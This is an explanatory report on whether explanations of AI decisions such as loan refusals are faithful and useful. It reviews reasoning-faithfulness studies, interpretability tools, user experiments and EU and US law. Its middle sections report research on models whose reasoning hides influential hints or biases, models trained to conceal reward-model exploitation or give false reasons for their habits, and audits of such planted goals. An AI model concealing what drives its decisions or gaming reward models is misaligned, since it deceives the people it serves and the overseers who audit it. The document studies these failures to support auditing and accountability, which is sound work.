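Young's own rates were higher. Hints changed 10,276 answers, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8%, nearly twice its rate in Anthropic's study. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed since 2025, and that the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement.

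The results depend heavily on the judging method. The table compares the main judge with a second method, which combined a keyword search with judgments from three other language models on the unclear cases.

| Hint | Acknowledged, main judge | Acknowledged, keywords and three judges |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly chose this option before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor favours this option | 53.9% | 97.3% |
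| Data attached to the question give this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained the answer key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor hint has the second-lowest rate under the main judge and the highest under the keyword search. The keyword search counted any mention of the professor's view, while the main judge looked for reasoning that depended on it. The reasoning nearly always mentioned the professor's view, but in almost half the cases the judge did not find that it relied on that view.

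A refused applicant would probably see only the final answer, which disclosed much less than the reasoning. In a rougher keyword comparison, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the rates were 93% and zero. Some of the difference may arise because the final answers are brief.

Zaman and Srivastava object to the hint test because a hint can shape the written steps without appearing in them. According to Exame, they found that for some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test passed other measures of faithfulness. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) tests directly whether the reasoning drives the answer by inserting errors into the reasoning and checking whether they carry through. It finds that this depends on the difficulty of the task. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026)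 cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well, but also that models can keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. A loan application with a few clear entries is probably easy enough for a model to decide without written reasoning. More generally, the UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that allow AI systems to be monitored are weakening.

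### Factors that the reasoning leaves out

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, looked for factors that influenced seven models' loan, hiring and university admissions decisions but that the models' reasoning usually omitted. A language model first proposed factors that might matter, then produced two versions of each application that differed in one factor. The researchers counted a factor as a hidden influence if it changed the acceptance rate by a statistically significant amount and the reasoning cited it in at most 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

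Claude Sonnet 4 refused one loan application and approved another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. In its reasoning for the refusal, the model treated the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern, but in its reasoning for the approval, it described the same ratio as less important than the applicant's creditworthiness. Across 2,500 synthetic applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in its reasoning in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed.

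The objection to the hint test does little to help an applicant in this example. Religion may have changed how the model described her debt, and that description may then have led to the refusal. The reasoning would have driven the decision, as Zaman and Srivastava's argument allows, but the applicant would try to reduce her debt without learning that religion had played a part.

The omitted factors included some that were not demographic, such as formality. Two of the models approved applications written in formal language 3.3 and 4.4 percentage points more often than informal ones. Checking a model's written reasoning for signs of bias is also unreliable. In *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?*, Rajwal, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured 11 kinds of bias in five models and found that bias in the written steps was only loosely related to bias in the output, with a correlation below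 0.6 in most cases.

To check their method, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed a model to secretly favour or penalise certain applicants. The method found 34 of the 40 biases introduced this way. However, it can test only the factors that the first language model proposes, and changing one factor in a text may accidentally change others. A quality check removed 42% of the proposed factors for this reason.

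A lender's model would often read bank statements, emails and other documents instead of a list of facts. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested how the location and form of information affect the reasoning of 15 models. They gave each model information about a person's preferences, such as political views, and asked it to write something on which people with opposing preferences would differ. The information appeared either in the user's message or in a software tool's output, and either as a plain summary or as raw material such as emails.

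When the models gave answers that matched the preference, their reasoning mentioned a decision to follow it less often if the information came from a tool rather than a message. This was true of every model, with gaps of 8 to 77 percentage points. The reasoning also mentioned the decision less often when the model had to infer the preference from raw material. Instructing the models to attribute information to its source narrowed the gap between tools and messages for only seven of them, sometimes by making the reasoning about messages less complete.

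These rates may exaggerate the omissions. Answers matched the preference in 43% to 58% of cases, but each scenario had two sides, so some answers would have matched by chance, with no influence to disclose. If tool results influenced the models less, chance matches would make up more of the matching answers there, and part of the gap would be an artefact.

### Reasons given afterwards

When someone asks a language model why it made a decision, its reply is a new output that cannot have influenced the decision. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes cases in which models wrote "I don't see any hints in this question" although a hint had demonstrably affected their answers.

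Training can change how a model explains its behaviour without changing the behaviour itself. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained a model to add unusual details to its answers, such as film recommendations and probabilities restated as odds. When a user asked about these habits, the model at first attributed them to flaws in its training. After the researchers trained it to conceal the cause, it replied that it found odds helpful for expressing probabilities, and it kept adding them.

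The first reply was accurate largely because the researchers had trained the model on documents that described those flaws. A lender's model would have no such documents about how it treats late payments unless someone had studied that and included the findings in its training data.

A model's replies can also suggest problems that do not exist. *AuditBench*, by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), includes a technique that adjusts a model's internal activity to make its answers more honest. The adjusted models often reported faults they did not have, so the investigators followed false leads.

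An applicant might instead ask for a counterfactual explanation, a description of what would have changed the decision. Arcuschin and colleagues cite research showing that language models cannot reliably produce these for their own decisions, because the changes they suggest are either larger than necessary or too small to change the decision. The lender would therefore have to test any suggestion by running the model on the altered application.

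### Readings of the model's internal activity

Researchers can avoid relying on what a model writes by examining its activations, the lists of numbers that it calculates as it processes text. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that splits these numbers into candidate concepts. (Researchers call the concepts features, but they are not input variables such as income.) For a list of activations $h$, it calculates

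$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each number in $z$ is the strength of one candidate concept, and $\hat{h}$ is an attempt to rebuild $h$ from those concepts. The function $\sigma$ sets most of the strengths to zero, so that only a few concepts are active at a time. Training adjusts the weights $W$ and the constants $b$ to minimise

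$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}(z)$$

where the first term is the error in rebuilding the activations and the second is an optional penalty, with weight $\alpha$, that controls how many concepts are active. Researchers then look at the passages that activate a concept, or have a language model do so, and give it a description such as "criticism of regulation".

The concepts that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds depend on its training text. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* examined a small chat model in which earlier research had linked a pattern of activity to refusing requests. Autoencoders trained on web text could not rebuild this pattern from a few meaningful concepts, while one trained on chat data did better. The results are preliminary and concern one model and one pattern.

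This resembles the problem of reference data in SHAP, where an unsuitable sample produces a misleading explanation even though the model is unchanged. If an auditor examined a lender's model with an autoencoder trained on web pages, the autoencoder might have no concept for something that occurs mainly in loan files. The auditor could not conclude that the model had ignored a concept just because it was missing from the results.

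The concepts an autoencoder finds also depend on chance during training. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders with about 131,000 concepts on the same model and data, changing only the random seed. Only 30% of the concepts appeared in every run. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, got a more favourable result with 96 smaller autoencoders trained on GPT-2, an early language model. On average, a concept from one run reappeared in about 75% of the others.

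Gerasimov and colleagues argue that the unstable concepts matter little. Removing them harmed GPT-2's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many. The unstable concepts often responded to punctuation or fragments of words. Together they covered much the same part of the activations in every run, so the autoencoders seem to have divided the same information in different ways. But these results are averages over large amounts of text. A concept that is rarely active could still decide the outcome of one application, and an auditor who ran a single autoencoder would not know whether another run would find it.

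A meaningful description does not show that the model uses the concept, or even that it has learned anything. Gerasimov and colleagues cite an experiment by Heap and colleagues, who trained autoencoders on networks with random weights and still got plausible descriptions. Some saliency maps also still looked plausible after Adebayo and colleagues randomised image networks. An auditor should therefore test whether the model uses a concept by changing the concept's strength and seeing whether the decision changes.

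### Audits of models with a planted goal

In 2025 Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether auditors could discover a goal planted in a language model. During training, an automatic scoring program called a reward model often grades a language model's answers. The researchers trained a model on invented documents about flaws in reward models, then trained it to exploit the flaws and conceal that it was doing so. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its goal, and three found it.

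Anthropic later gave the same task to AI agents. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent found the goal in 13% of attempts, and that pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. These rates may be too optimistic because the researchers had also used the task while developing the agents. Searching the training data and reading the model's internal activity were both key to success.

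Access to training data also helped with the internal readings, because the autoencoder in the original audit had been trained on the invented documents. In their replication, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues used an ordinary autoencoder that had not been trained on those documents. It still contained a concept that was active when the model exploited the flaws, but in the original model this concept was active mainly on chemistry and other technical text. The researchers do not know whether it would have led an auditor to the goal. Questioning the model and prompting it in unusual ways revealed almost nothing.

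AuditBench tests auditing tools on a larger scale, with 56 models that have 14 kinds of planted behaviour. An AI investigator could chat with each model and use one additional tool, and it succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right. None of the tools searched the training data.

With chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having another model write many passages for the audited model to continue. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall but helped in some cases. On a group of models that were sceptical of laws regulating AI, one sparse autoencoder raised the investigator's successes from one in 16 attempts to eight, while three other tools raised them to 14 or 15.

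Results also depended on how the researchers planted and concealed the behaviour. Average success across the tools was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest. An audit that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that a model has no hidden behaviour, unless the auditors have shown that their methods work on models trained similarly. Planted behaviours may also be easier to find than natural ones, because narrow training can leave recognisable traces.

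Audits are more successful when the model does not hide its behaviour. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report that a person working with an automated agent identified all three models that researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic openly, and flagged neither of two harmless ones. A bias in lending could resemble either open or hidden behaviour, because the model may not reveal the bias in conversation even if nobody trained it to conceal it.

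### When a language model refuses an applicant

Suppose a language model refused the woman with the three false late payments, and its letter mentioned only her income. She could not conclude from the letter that the late payments had made no difference, and even the model's full reasoning might not show whether they had.

The lender could settle it by correcting the record and running the model again, as with the loan formula. But language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same application can get different decisions, and the lender would need to run each version more than once. If the model approved her in 20% of runs with the false payments and in 60% without them, 20 runs of each version would have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The lender would also have to justify leaving her approval to chance even when her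 record is correct.

A smaller influence is practically impossible to detect in an individual case. If a sentence about religion raised her chance of approval from 50% to 53.7%, the lender would need to run each version nearly 2,900 times to have the same chance of detecting it. A regulator could look for such effects across thousands of applications, using a method like Arcuschin and colleagues'. The regulator would need to be able to submit applications, but would not need access to the model's internals or training data.

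Both tests require the model that made the decision, the lender's instructions and every document the model read. A lender that rents its model from another company may not be able to keep the version it used. Young used DeepSeek-R1 through an outside service and could not rule out that the model had changed since Anthropic's study. If the lender's model changed between the woman's refusal and her complaint, a new run would show how the current model treats her application, but not why the earlier one refused it.

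## Experiments on people who receive explanations

Loan applicants like the woman in the example usually cannot rerun the lender's model. They have to decide from a letter whether to accept the refusal, change their application or dispute it. Explanations support accountability only if such readers can use them to challenge a decision. Researchers have tested parts of this premise by giving people explanations and recording what they do.

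### Refused borrowers

John-Mathews (2021), in *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI*, asked 400 French adults to imagine that a bank's algorithm had refused them a loan of €1,500 over 26 months. The first group of 100 received no explanation, the second saw SHAP values, and the third saw counterfactuals for the amount and the duration. The fourth saw a points system listing the points for each feature and the total needed for approval. Participants rated how well they could improve their application and predict the results of other applications, then answered two questions on each.

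| Explanation | Felt able to improve the application (1–7) | Correct answers on improving it (out of 2) | Felt able to predict other results (1–7) | Correct answers on other results (out of 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.97 | 0.49 | 3.93 | 0.78 |
| SHAP values | 4.46 | 0.55 | 4.31 | 0.80 |
| Counterfactuals | 4.86 | 1.05 | 4.36 | 0.56 |
| Points system | 4.84 | 1.36 | 5.02 | 1.22 |

SHAP values made people feel more capable without improving their answers on either subject. They did help people recognise whether their years of employment and instalment rate had counted for or against them (1.52 correct answers, compared with 1.06 without an explanation). But a list of contributions doesn't show what a different amount or duration would have done. Counterfactuals helped people predict that, but people who saw them were worse at predicting the effect of other changes than people who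 saw no explanation. John-Mathews suggests that the counterfactuals distracted them from the other features. The points system improved scores on every subject.

The correct answers came from the bank's model, and some are counterintuitive. For example, asking for €3,500 instead of €1,500 would improve the chance of approval, much like the odd pattern Freiesleben and colleagues found in German credit data. That may be why people without an explanation scored worse than random guessing. A high score therefore shows that someone learned the bank's rules, even if the rules were bad. Participants did not have to judge whether the refusal was justified.

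### Noticing a model's mistakes

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether explanations help people catch an AI system's errors. In the experiment, 100 students each worked on ten visual puzzles, choosing the missing panel from eight options. The AI answered six of the ten correctly. One group of 20 students worked alone, and another saw only the AI's answer. The other three groups saw the answer with either a heatmap, the AI's probability for each option, or an explanation written by a language model.

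When the AI was wrong, people shown a written explanation found the right answer in 16.2% of cases, compared with 37.5% for people shown probabilities. The differences among the four kinds of AI support narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.055). The written explanations also came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the probabilities from DCNet, a network trained on such puzzles, and one model's mistakes may have been easier to spot.

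The students got 24.6% of the puzzles right alone and between 53.5% and 60.5% with the AI's help. They would have got 60% right by accepting every AI answer, so on average the extra information helped them very little.

Explanations can raise confidence without improving judgement. In an experiment by Cohen and colleagues, 27 students answered each puzzle three times: alone, after seeing the AI's answer, and after seeing an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer, then was 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence rose only after the explanation, from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes a similar result by Steyvers and colleagues, who found in experiments with 301 people that longer explanations increased confidence in a language model's answers but not the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.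 In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people followed a model more often when its predictions came with explanations, but much of the increase was in following wrong predictions, and their overall accuracy hardly changed.

Some experiments did not find this effect. Sun compared two kinds of explanation with no explanation in a fact-checking task, and neither kind changed people's confidence or how much they said they relied on the AI. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020) also found that explanations of single predictions had no clear effect on trust or accuracy, but showing the model's confidence did affect trust.

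*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments on whether interpretable models, which show readers the real calculation, avoid these problems. The 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Both groups saw the same predictions, but only one also saw the model's formula. The simplest formula used two features, adding $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot.

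People who saw this short formula were the best at predicting the model's prices, but on ordinary apartments their own estimates were no closer to the model's than other participants' were. Everyone then saw a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, which the model priced far too high. In the first two experiments, people who could see a formula gave estimates closer to the inflated price than people who could not.

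Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers distracted people from the apartment. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they learned about the model, and seeing the formula no longer affected how well they corrected the error. In the fourth, some participants saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among those who got no warning, people who saw the formula again did worse than people who didn't. The warning improved estimates, and among those who got it, the difference between the two groups was no longer significant.

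The warning was about the input rather than the model. A note telling the woman that the lender had estimated her late payments would also be about the input, so the result gives some reason to expect that people would act on such a note. But people in the experiment could see all the apartment's details and were explicitly asked in the warning to take them into account. A borrower or doctor who learns that a value is an estimate still has to work out how much it could have changed the result.

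### Doctors and a biased model

Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the United States. The participants read descriptions and viewed chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure, then judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Their accuracy was 73% without AI. They then saw predictions from an ordinary model for some patients and from a deliberately biased one for others. Half of the participants also saw heatmaps showing which areas of the X-ray had influenced the model.

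The ordinary model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points on its own and by 4.4 points with heatmaps. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points on its own and by 9.1 points with heatmaps. The latter difference of about two points was not significant, and its confidence interval ran from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2 points. Heatmaps may help somewhat, but even a gain of 7.2 points would leave more than a third of the biased model's harm to accuracy.

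The heatmaps failed even though they contained evidence of the bias. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, one model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over, and its heatmaps highlighted irrelevant signs such as low bone density. To recognise the fault, a doctor would have had to notice that the model was relying on bone, infer that bone density was a stand-in for age, and then discount the prediction. DeGrave and colleagues did find shortcuts in X-ray models with the help of saliency maps, but they were investigating the models and followed up the maps with experiments. Jabbour's participants were diagnosing patients and saw only three predictions from a biased model.

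Explanations also add little when the model is good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reviews a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heatmap, and the gain from the heatmap was not statistically significant. Doctors' opinions of explanations are also not enough to show whether the explanations matter. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, doctors treating simulated cases of sepsis rated the usefulness of an AI's explanations, and their ratings did not correlate with how closely they followed its suggestions.

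### Tasks in which explanations helped

Cohen and colleagues got a much better result with logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. Eighty students, in four groups of 20, each answered ten questions with the help of ChatGPT-5, which again got six of them right.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Accepted the AI's correct answers | Corrected its wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
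|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Explanation by a language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Only the students who read the language model's explanations did better than the AI alone. They were also more accurate overall than each of the other groups, a statistically significant difference. It is less certain that they corrected more errors, because the paper reports the same test statistic for corrections as for accuracy, and one of the two is probably a misprint. The probabilities were of little use because the model was often almost certain of its wrong answers.

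An LSAT question contains everything a reader needs to check an argument about it, so the reader can see whether an explanation misreads a premise. Similarly, when an AI highlights part of an X-ray, radiologists can look at the spot and judge whether it is a lesion. In the study that Hatherley and colleagues cite, radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate with highlighted images than with the AI's answer alone. They were also more likely to follow the AI when it was right and overrule it when it was wrong. With John-Mathews's points system, people could also check the result by adding up the points themselves.

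These readers had the material and the skill to check the explanation. In the visual puzzles, by contrast, students had to translate a written explanation into shapes, and most could not have solved the puzzle alone. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023) reports research suggesting that people would also make fewer mistakes if engaging with an explanation took less effort or brought them a larger benefit.

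The pattern comes from comparing experiments that differed in many ways. Cohen and colleagues point out that their two tasks also involved different models and explanations, so they cannot isolate what caused the results to differ. Explanations that people can check also don't always help much. The experts and the language model both explained the LSAT questions in plain text, but students who read the experts' explanations did far worse than students who read the language model's.

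If the pattern holds, an explanation would help the woman more in disputing the late payments on her record than in disputing how heavily the model penalises them.

### Trust and appeals

Someone who could check an explanation may decide not to, particularly if it makes the decision seem fair. Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine losing a court case that a judge had decided with the help of AI. One group received no explanation, another learned how the AI worked, and a third learned how it had reached its recommendation. UCD Smurfit School's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* reports that explanations raised confidence in the reliability of the process from 2.82 to 4.22 on a seven-point scale. The intention to appeal fell from 5.26 in the group without an explanation to 4.46 in the group told how the AI worked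 and 4.33 in the group told how it had reached its recommendation.

The explanations may have given people better grounds for accepting the decision. An appeal takes time and money, and someone who suspects that a machine decided at random may reasonably choose not to appeal after learning that the decision wasn't random. Alternatively, explanations may make people less inclined to question a decision, whether or not it is right.

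Two of the results favour the second reading. A description of how the AI worked, which contained nothing about the person's own case, produced about 86% of the reduction produced by the account of the recommendation. The strongest link between explanations and trust was a feeling of being treated with respect, which accounted for 61% to 72% of the relationship, and a court can show respect even when its decision is wrong. Hatherley and colleagues also cite an experiment by Eiband and colleagues in which explanations with no real content produced about as much self-reported trust as genuine ones. Still, a general description can be good evidence that a system is reliable, so these results do not rule out the first reading.

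Explanations can also affect how fair a decision seems. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia found that people considered AI judges less fair than human ones, but that the gap narrowed when the AI's rulings were easier to interpret. The study measured people's impressions of a procedure, which could improve even if the procedure became no better at correcting mistakes.

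To separate the two readings, researchers would have to vary whether the decision is right. Suppose a lender refuses 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, and half of each group appeals when there is no explanation. If explanations merely reassure people, appeals might fall to 40% in both groups, which would mean 100 fewer appeals in total and 10 fewer wrongful refusals challenged. If explanations inform people, appeals might fall to 30% among those rightly refused and rise to 70% among those wrongly refused, which would mean 160 fewer appeals in total but 20 more wrongful refusals challenged. The average intention to appeal falls in both cases, so researchers cannot use it to tell them apart.

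An experiment could randomly give people a right or wrong decision, with a genuine explanation, an empty one or none. Some of the wrong decisions should rest on a false entry that participants could recognise, such as the woman's late payments. Participants should pay a small fee to appeal and win money if they succeed, because merely saying they would appeal costs nothing. Detecting a fall in appeals from 50% to 40% among people with wrong decisions would take nearly 400 people in each group compared.

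Another useful control is to give people a false explanation of a real recommendation. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes using this control in ten cases where doctors chose insulin doses. The researchers shuffled the contributions among the features without telling the doctors. If readers accept shuffled explanations as readily as genuine ones, their acceptance cannot depend on the content of the explanations.

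Imagined refusals may also be a poor guide to what people do when they lose a real case. Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of research on AI in the UK justice system, found no study of the effects on people whose own cases had gone through an AI-assisted process. A court or lender could test this by sending explanations to a random half of the people it decides against and counting the successful appeals in each half. In the example above, if every justified appeal succeeded, there would be 50 successes per 1,000 refusals without explanations, 40 with merely reassuring ones and 70 with informative ones. The test works without knowing in advance which decisions are wrong, as long as the appeals body can recognise a mistake.

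## Laws, court cases and regulators' decisions

An appeal can correct a mistake only if the person affected can find the mistake and somebody has a duty to reconsider the decision. Laws in Europe and the United States help people find mistakes through two kinds of rights. A right to an explanation generally requires an organisation to give the reasons that actually produced its decision, so the explanation must be faithful to the model. A right of access and correction lets people check the data held about them. Neither right requires a lender to show an applicant that its model's reasons are true of the people the model scores.

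### The EU court's ruling on credit scores

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects, such as an automatic refusal of credit. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. The person can usually demand human review and contest the decision, and can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this phrase meant an explanation of the individual decision, until the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that it does.

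The case began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet. The agency told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the score it disclosed to her indicated very good credit. But in the assessment the operator used, the agency had rated her as not creditworthy. An Austrian court saw clear signs that the agency's information was false. If it was, the agency had explained a different calculation from the one that led to the refusal.

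Austria's data protection authority ordered the agency to disclose more, and in October 2019 a federal court confirmed that the agency had broken the law. The agency still disclosed nothing more. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the judgment, decided that the agency had already told CK enough. CK sued again, and the Austrian court hearing that case asked the Court of Justice what the agency had to provide. The Court of Justice answered in February 2025, more than five years after CK first won in court.

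The Court of Justice held that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step in the calculation is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. People must be able to understand which of their data the organisation used. The judges added that, for a credit score, a national court could accept a counterfactual explanation, which states how far different data would have changed the result.

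The words "actually applied" mean that an explanation must be faithful to the model, but the judgment gives people little help in checking whether it is. The Austrian court's expert had wanted CK to receive the formula, the value it assigned to each of her characteristics, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could test the explanation against other results. The Austrian court also asked whether an explanation must contain enough information for the person to verify it. The Court of Justice answered that question together with two others and did not set such a requirement. If an organisation objects that the information includes trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. A judge might therefore be able to check an explanation that the applicant cannot.

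The court treated errors in the data as a separate matter. Another part of the same GDPR article entitles people to a copy of their data, and they can then demand corrections. The woman with the three false late payments would need both the explanation and the copy, because a truthful explanation might mention only her income, and the copy would not show which entries decided her case.

### European rules on credit and high-risk AI

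The EU's new consumer credit directive has applied since 20 November 2026. When a lender's assessment of a borrower involves automated processing, the borrower can request a clear explanation of the assessment and its logic, express a view and have a person review the decision. Unlike the GDPR's restriction on solely automated decisions, these rights also apply when a person makes the final decision, so a lender can't avoid them by having an employee sign the refusal. The directive also requires lenders to base the assessment on relevant and accurate information about the borrower's finances, and to verify it appropriately. This duty covers information about the applicant, but not the past loans used to train the model.

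Article 10 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, requires the training data for high-risk systems, which include most credit scoring, to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Article 86 gives people affected by a decision based on such a system a right to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The two articles are not connected, so an organisation could satisfy Article 86 without mentioning the quality of its data. Article 86 also applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, and other EU law largely provides it for loans.

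The EU has delayed the AI Act's high-risk rules to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter, on remedies, and was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them are among those delayed, so it is doubtful that anyone can rely on Article 86 before December 2027.

### The Dutch regulator's draft guidance

On 21 April 2026, the Dutch data protection authority proposed draft guidance on which methods of explanation satisfy these laws. According to a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026), the authority wants explanations to help people check the accuracy of their data as well as contest decisions. An organisation would have to tell anyone who asked which personal data it used as factors, how much each factor counted, what intermediate scores the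 system produced and how the data related to the decision. One request would then give people much of the information that the Court of Justice divided between two rights.

PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026), an article on a marketing news site, reports that the Dutch data protection authority's draft ranks models by how easy they are to explain. The easiest, such as small decision trees, have outputs that change in proportion to the inputs, move in only one direction as an input increases, and depend on few interacting factors. Some of the theorems on explanations also give more favourable results under similar conditions.

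For more complex models, the draft discusses SHAP, LIME and counterfactuals, but it cites research that found none of them complete enough for a person to check a decision. Organisations may therefore have to add further information. For opaque models, whose many inputs affect the result in no consistent pattern, the authority thinks no adequate technique exists yet. An organisation would have to check whether it could explain such a model's decisions before using it. Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority closes consultation on guidance addressing the right to explanation* (2026) concludes that organisations using models such as large neural networks are unlikely to meet their obligations.

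The draft also rejects explanations that a language model gives of itself. Suppose a model gives 3 as the square root of 9 and explains that 3 times 3 is 9. This explanation supports the answer but doesn't describe how the model produced it.

The authority's advice on wording is less demanding. PPC Land reports that in the draft the authority criticises a letter telling an applicant that she "scored high on FEAT_1_V.0.1" and prefers one stating that the amount requested was the most significant factor. The second letter is much easier to understand, but it does not state whether a smaller loan would have been approved or whom the lender compared her with. As the loan example showed, changing the comparison group can change the main reason.

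These proposals are not final. The consultation closed on 26 May, and the finished guidance is due later in 2026, according to a workshop notice, CPDP's *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*. If the authority keeps its position on opaque models, a lender could comply by choosing a simpler model. The lender could also have an employee make the final decision, but the consumer credit directive would still entitle applicants to an explanation.

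### Adverse action notices and state rules in the United States

US lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. An adverse action notice must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. The reasons must describe the factors actually scored, even if the applicant cannot see what they have to do with repaying a loan. If the age of her car was a principal reason, for example, the lender must say so, but it need not explain how or why the car's age counted against her. The rule therefore requires fidelity to the model, whether or not the model's reasons are good ones. Lenders still have some choice of which reasons to give because, as Shanklin and colleagues showed, they can divide the same score among the factors in several defensible ways.

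The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, said in circulars in 2022 and 2023 that a lender using AI could not excuse vague reasons by citing its model's complexity, or just pick the closest reason on a sample form. Circulars are only guidance, and the bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025. The duty to give specific and accurate reasons comes from the statute and the regulation, so it applies whether or not the circulars remain in force.

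A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, covers errors in credit reports. If a lender refuses someone because of a credit report, it must name the agency that supplied it. The applicant can then get a free copy and dispute any entry. The agency normally has 30 days to investigate, and it must correct or delete information that it cannot verify. If the false late payments came from such a report, this law would help the woman more than a better explanation would, because the agency would have to verify the entries. But the lender would not have to reconsider the refused application, and the dispute procedure does not cover missing values that the lender estimated itself.

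State rules due to apply from January 2027 extend the right to be given reasons to decisions outside credit. In California, businesses that let automated technology replace or largely replace human judgement in decisions about jobs, housing and other important matters will have to explain its logic and the outcome to people who ask. The state's privacy law exempts much of the financial data that federal law already covers, so the effect on lending will be smaller. Colorado's AI Act, as the legislature passed it in 2024, gave people who receive an adverse decision three rights: a statement of the principal reasons, a chance to correct wrong data, and an appeal to a human where feasible. The legislature then postponed the act, so the 2024 wording is only a guide to what organisations in Colorado will have to do.

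### Idaho's care budgets: K.W. v. Armstrong

Rights like these matter only if people can use them to find faults in real systems. One of the best-documented attempts was in Idaho, where Medicaid, a public health insurance programme, pays for care that lets adults with developmental disabilities live at home or in the community instead of in an institution. The state's Department of Health and Welfare gives each of about 3,600 participants a yearly budget that the cost of their care can't exceed. In July 2011 the department sent out notices of reduced budgets. According to Courthouse News, people who sued said that the department had cut their benefits by as much as 42% and had called its methods "secrets".

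The arithmetic was as simple as that of the invented loan formula. The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) describes how an assessor interviews each participant, fills in a form of about six pages and enters the answers into a computer. The software starts with a fixed sum and adds or subtracts an amount for each answer. One woman's calculation started at $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, giving $30,167.94 before the remaining adjustments.

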